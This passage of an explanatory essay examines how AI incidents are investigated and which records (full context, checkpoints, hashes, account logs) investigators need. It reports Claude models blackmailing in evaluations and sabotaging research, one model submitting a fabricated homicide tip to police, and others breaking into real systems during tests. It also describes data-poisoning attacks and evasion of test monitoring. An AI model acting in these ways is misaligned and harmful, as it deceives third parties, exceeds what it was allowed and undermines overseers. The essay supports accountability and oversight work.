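Anthropic concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible for the blackmail. When it put a smaller model through a reduced version of its safety training, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests that this training was not causing the blackmail. But the run focused on safety data, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training for other skills.

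Another test varied the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. This fits the idea that the effects of safety training were tied to the Claude character and did not fully extend to other AI characters. The result doesn't show where the model learned how those other characters behave.

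In the supporting experiment, the researchers had a language model write fictional stories about AIs that behave well, without tailoring them to the blackmail scenario. They trained a model on these stories before a round of ordinary chat training, and it misbehaved less than a model that wasn't trained on the stories. With a larger collection that also included documents about Claude's principles, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

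This shows that text about AI can change how a model behaves, but it doesn't show that hostile stories caused the blackmail. Aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. To test whether the stories were the cause, researchers would have to remove them from the training data before pretraining.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents. One model's documents described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well. Each test question offered a good and a bad action. The researchers based some questions on articles and wrote artificial documents to match them. They based the rest on textbooks and wrote no matching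 documents.

| Text used for pretraining | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI reduced bad choices on both sets of questions, which is causal evidence that such text affects the model's choices. But the filter removed neutral and friendly text along with the hostile text. A model that guesses will also choose the bad action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model became less certain rather than more hostile. The added documents had no effect on the textbook questions.

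After all four models were trained further to be safe and helpful, the model given extra hostile text made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, although adding such documents in other ways did produce a lasting increase in bad choices. The experiments used small models answering multiple-choice questions. The results make Anthropic's explanation more plausible, but nobody has retrained Claude without stories about hostile AI to see whether it still resorts to blackmail.

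## The records an investigation needs

OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward because it had kept answers from training and could compare their scores. Outsiders had no such records for Tay. Even a company that has the records may not check them in time. In 2026, Anthropic took more than two months to discover from its own logs that one of its models had sent the police a false tip about a murder.

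### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of July 18, 2026, an automated test sent Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to randomly selected web pages to make up example tasks and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

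Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after it was submitted, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, or on October 8, according to a note in Anthropic's own report. The police had not known about the tip until then. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

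Reconstructing the incident required records from both the police and Anthropic. The police record gave the time of the submission, 11:27 p.m., but the sender had left no name, so nothing obvious connected it to Anthropic. Anthropic's log showed which model sent the message, and what task and rules it was working under. The company could also compare the message with the page, which contained no description of a suspect, so the model had made up the one it sent.

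Anthropic's explanation is that Claude was producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. This fits the instructions, which asked for example tasks and did not fully cover forms. But the tip would read the same if someone had hidden a command in the page telling AI agents to fill in the form. There is no sign that anyone did, but a copy of everything the model read would show whether they had. Engineers could also use that copy to rerun the test offline with a rule against submitting forms, since rerunning it on the live site might send the police another false tip.

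### Logs that nobody had searched

The log of the tip existed from the first night, but its discovery was delayed because nobody had searched for that kind of behaviour and the police website had filtered the message out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the tip in its own category, submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The other categories include running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting around a token or a fee to reach data.

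A more serious set of incidents shows how hard it is to search such logs. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. The tests had told them that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three searches:

- An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30.
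- In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.
- Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

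Anthropic published these results on September 9, nearly three weeks before it found the police tip. The two findings are consistent, because the company considers the tip much less severe than the break-ins. But a search for break-ins can miss other misbehaviour, so investigators should report what they searched for as well as what they found.

Anthropic has since added monitoring during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action if the model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier probably would not have stopped the tip, because the model was supposed to visit real websites. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic later built tools that blocked all the cases in its October report. This is weak evidence that the tools would block the next unexpected action, because engineers can design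 tools around cases they already know.

A complete transcript also lets investigators test a possible cause. Anthropic edited the record of one break-in to make it clearer that the systems were real, then ran Claude Mythos 5 from the edited version. It reports that the model still attacked, although the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. In that case, the model's belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could repeat the analysis.

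### Which record answers which question

The table groups the records by what investigators want to know.

| Subject | Question | Record |
|---|---|---|
| The incident | What did the model read before it acted? | The full context, including files, search results and earlier messages |
| | What had the developer and operator told it to do? | The version of every instruction, with the time of each change |
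| | Which model was it? | The exact model version and its settings |
| | What did a web page contain at that moment? | A saved copy of the retrieved page |
| Coordination | Did several accounts act together? | Account details and the time of each request |
| | Did organised voting affect training? | Each vote, with its account, time and the answer it rated |
| Training | Where did a text come from, and when? | The source address and collection time |
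| | Is this the same text the model learned from? | A content hash, a short code calculated from the text |
| | At what point did the model learn from it? | The training stage |
| | When did the behaviour first appear? | Saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during training |

The most important record is the full context, including the text of any web page the model read. A log with only the user's question and the model's answer would leave out a command hidden in a page. Recording the page's address isn't enough, since the owner may have edited the page before investigators see it.

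Public prompt histories help only if they include the instructions the model was using at the time. Anthropic publishes a system prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 that deals largely with its consumer products, but in the police incident the model had been given instructions for a test. Investigators also need a record of the model's settings. In March 2026 Claude Code got worse after Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a log that contained only the model's name would not have shown the change.

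Checkpoints can narrow a search of the training data. Suppose a developer saved 64 checkpoints at equal intervals and the last one shows the harmful behaviour. Engineers test the 32nd. If it shows the behaviour, they test the 16th, and if not, the 48th, halving the remaining range each time. Six tests are enough to find the first bad checkpoint, provided the behaviour never disappears once the model has learned it. For a model trained on 3.2 billion documents, the interval just before that checkpoint would contain about 50 million.

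This works best if the planted documents entered training together. In the experiment with 250 documents, the researchers scattered them at random, so the last interval would contain only the few that finally made the behaviour visible. The engineers would have to use those few to look for the rest, for example by searching for a phrase they share.

When an earlier model wrote the fine-tuning examples, as may have happened with OpenAI's goblins, a source address is of little use. Investigators need a record of how the earlier model produced the examples.

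### When a page changes after someone lists it

Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. This allows an attack called split-view poisoning, in which the developer downloads something different from what the list's compiler saw at the same address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculated that buying expired domains for $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million images.

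In an invented example, the compiler of a dataset checks the humour site near Harnley in March and adds it to the dataset's list of sites. In June the owner lets the domain expire, and the property company buys it and replaces the jokes with warnings about the water. A developer downloads the site in September and trains a model on it. The dataset's documentation would accurately describe the small humour site that the compiler checked, but not the company's pages that the model learned from.

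A hash function can detect whether a page has changed. It turns a text of any length into a short code, which is 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 method. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write two different texts with the same SHA-256 code. If the dataset's compiler records each page's hash in March, the developer can recalculate it in September and discard any page whose hash has changed.

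Hashes are also useful after an incident. If the council sends the developer a suspicious page it saved in October, the developer can compare the page's hash with those in its training records. A match shows that the developer collected exactly this text. If there is no match, the model may still have learned from an earlier version or a copy with one extra comma.

The check also fails when a website compresses a photograph or changes the date at the bottom of a page, so strict checking discards much harmless data. Developers can reduce this loss by hashing only the article, without menus and advertisements. The old text can't be recovered from a hash, so an investigator who wants to know what changed needs a saved copy.

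A matching hash also doesn't show that the text was free of tampering before it was collected. An attacker can edit a Wikipedia page just before someone takes a training snapshot of the site. Everyone who downloads the snapshot then gets the planted text with the correct hash, even if a volunteer removed it from the live page an hour later. A record of the collection time helps here, because investigators can check the page's edit history to see who changed the text shortly before then.

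### What account logs reveal

Researchers who studied Moltbook had to infer coordination from public posts, but a company can see far more about its own customers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude.

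That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would look normal for a programmer, but the accounts stood out as a group. Anthropic said it had linked them through internet addresses, request metadata and other signs of shared infrastructure, and that some accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. A shared payment method is strong evidence for the same reason as the advertising account that DFRLab found on sites linked to TigerWeb.

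Anthropic named competitors but has not published the logs, so outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports each name. Many accounts may also share an internet address because they use the same reseller. The claim that accounts worked together is therefore easier to accept than the claim about who directed them.

These accounts were copying Claude, not trying to change what it said, but the same kind of log would help in a manipulation case. Microsoft could have used one to count how many of Tay's abusers arrived after the 4chan post. OpenAI would also need the feedback log to look for organised voting behind GPT-4o's flattery.

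### What EU and California law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or policing, from general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the Act, providers are the companies that develop a system or model and put it on the market, and deployers are the organisations that use a system. California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing used in training. The table summarises the main duties.

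| Rule | Who must act | What they must keep or disclose | Time limit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Keep automatic logs | At least six months | August 2, 2026 in the original Act |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest disruption | August 2, 2026 |
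| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Publish a summary of training content and keep technical documentation | Kept up to date | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on sale |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Keep model documentation and incident records | 10 years and 5 years | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
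| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |

The logging duty looks the most useful, but it may not apply to an incident in 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 depends on the same rules, because they determine which systems count as high-risk.

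The Act also does not specify exactly what most logs must contain. Article 12 requires them to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It sets out a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must include the input that led to a match. Logs that record the time of each request and any error message, but not the retrieved pages, might satisfy the article and still be useless for finding an instruction hidden in those pages.

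Six months can also be too short a time to keep transcripts. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, and a company that deleted transcripts after six months would have lost the transcript of it by then.

Article 73 would help with attribution. It requires a provider investigating a serious incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. In the fraudulent investment advice case described by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the model's maker had already updated it when the regulator arrived. The rule would still allow such an update once the authorities had been told, but the regulator would have a chance to ask for a copy first.

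The public summary of training content is much less precise than an investigator needs. Under the Commission's template, larger companies list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they collected. Someone could plant 250 documents on a small site that never appears in the list. Even if the site appeared, the summary would not identify the pages, their hashes or the training stage. The summary can show that a developer used a large source, but a domain's absence from it proves very little. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a similar high-level summary of their training data, including when they collected it.

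The technical documentation under Article 53 goes further. It covers where the data came from and how the provider selected it, but the provider has to show this documentation only to the authorities, when they request it. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

The code of practice is the most helpful of these texts for attribution. Under its safety chapter, an incident report should include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs that contributed to the model's output and any safeguards that failed. A company that takes this seriously has to save the context. But the code is voluntary, the reports don't have to be public, and the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones.

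SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep a general log of what a model read or did, but those that redact their published safety documents must keep the unredacted versions for five years. The critical safety incidents it defines mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a false tip in a spam folder would not qualify. The tip would probably not count as a serious incident under the EU rules either, even if it had happened in Europe.

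Both sets of deadlines also start when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic told the police nine or ten days after finding the tip, so it would have met a 15-day limit. The 72 days before it found the tip would not have counted, since neither law sets a general deadline for searching the logs.

### Privacy, cost and secrecy

Full logs contain what people tell a chatbot about their health, marriages and employers. EU data protection law requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it for a legitimate purpose, and a possible future investigation is a weak reason to keep everyone's conversations. Privacy and the preservation of evidence came into conflict in 2025, when a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, which the company normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new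 chats ended that September.

Keeping records for less time reduces the risk to users but limits what investigators can find. Under a 30-day limit, the record of the police tip would have been deleted on August 17. A 90-day limit would have kept that record long enough, but not the record of the January break-in. Companies can set different limits for different kinds of records. Automated tests contain few private conversations, so developers could keep those records for years. They could delete ordinary chats much sooner, unless someone reports an incident and an investigator asks them to preserve the relevant ones.

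Storage is not the main expense. A context of 100,000 tokens takes up roughly 400 kilobytes as plain text. A service that saved a million of them a day would accumulate about 73 terabytes in six months, which fits on four large hard drives. It could avoid duplicates by saving each retrieved page once and putting only the page's hash in each log. Checkpoints are larger. At two bytes per parameter, 64 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model take up 128 terabytes.

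Reading the logs costs more. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic. If each had contained 10,000 tokens, reading them all once would have cost $92,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, and a new question could require paying for another search. A cheap first scan reduces the cost, but the transcripts it wrongly rejects never reach the more careful reviewer.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It left out other details for the same reason. Outsiders could compare two accounts of the Philadelphia incident only because the police spoke publicly. Developers are also reluctant to reveal training data to competitors or anyone who might sue for copyright infringement.

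Restricted access is a reasonable compromise. An outside investigator can examine the records at the company, or send queries and receive only the results, under an agreement not to publish private material. Preparing to share records with METR had already led Anthropic to find the missed transcripts. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, said that the October disclosure underlined the need for independent verification.

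An outside investigator must also be able to trust that the company hasn't edited the records. A tamper-evident log uses hashes for this. Each entry's hash covers both its own text and the hash of the entry before it:

**hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, text of entry n)**

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The company could hide the change by recalculating all of these hashes, so it needs to deposit the latest hash with an outside party regularly, perhaps once a day. An investigator can then recalculate the chain and compare the results with the deposited hashes.

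A version of the chain also allows conversations to be deleted. The company puts a hash of each conversation in the chain and stores the conversation separately, so deleting a conversation leaves the chain intact. It should add a long random number to each conversation before calculating the hash, and delete the number along with the conversation. Otherwise someone could guess a short message, such as a name and a diagnosis, and check the guess against the hash.

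The chain proves only that nobody changed the entries after the deposit. The company could still have written a false entry or left one out. The police website's record of the Philadelphia tip was useful because Anthropic had no control over it.
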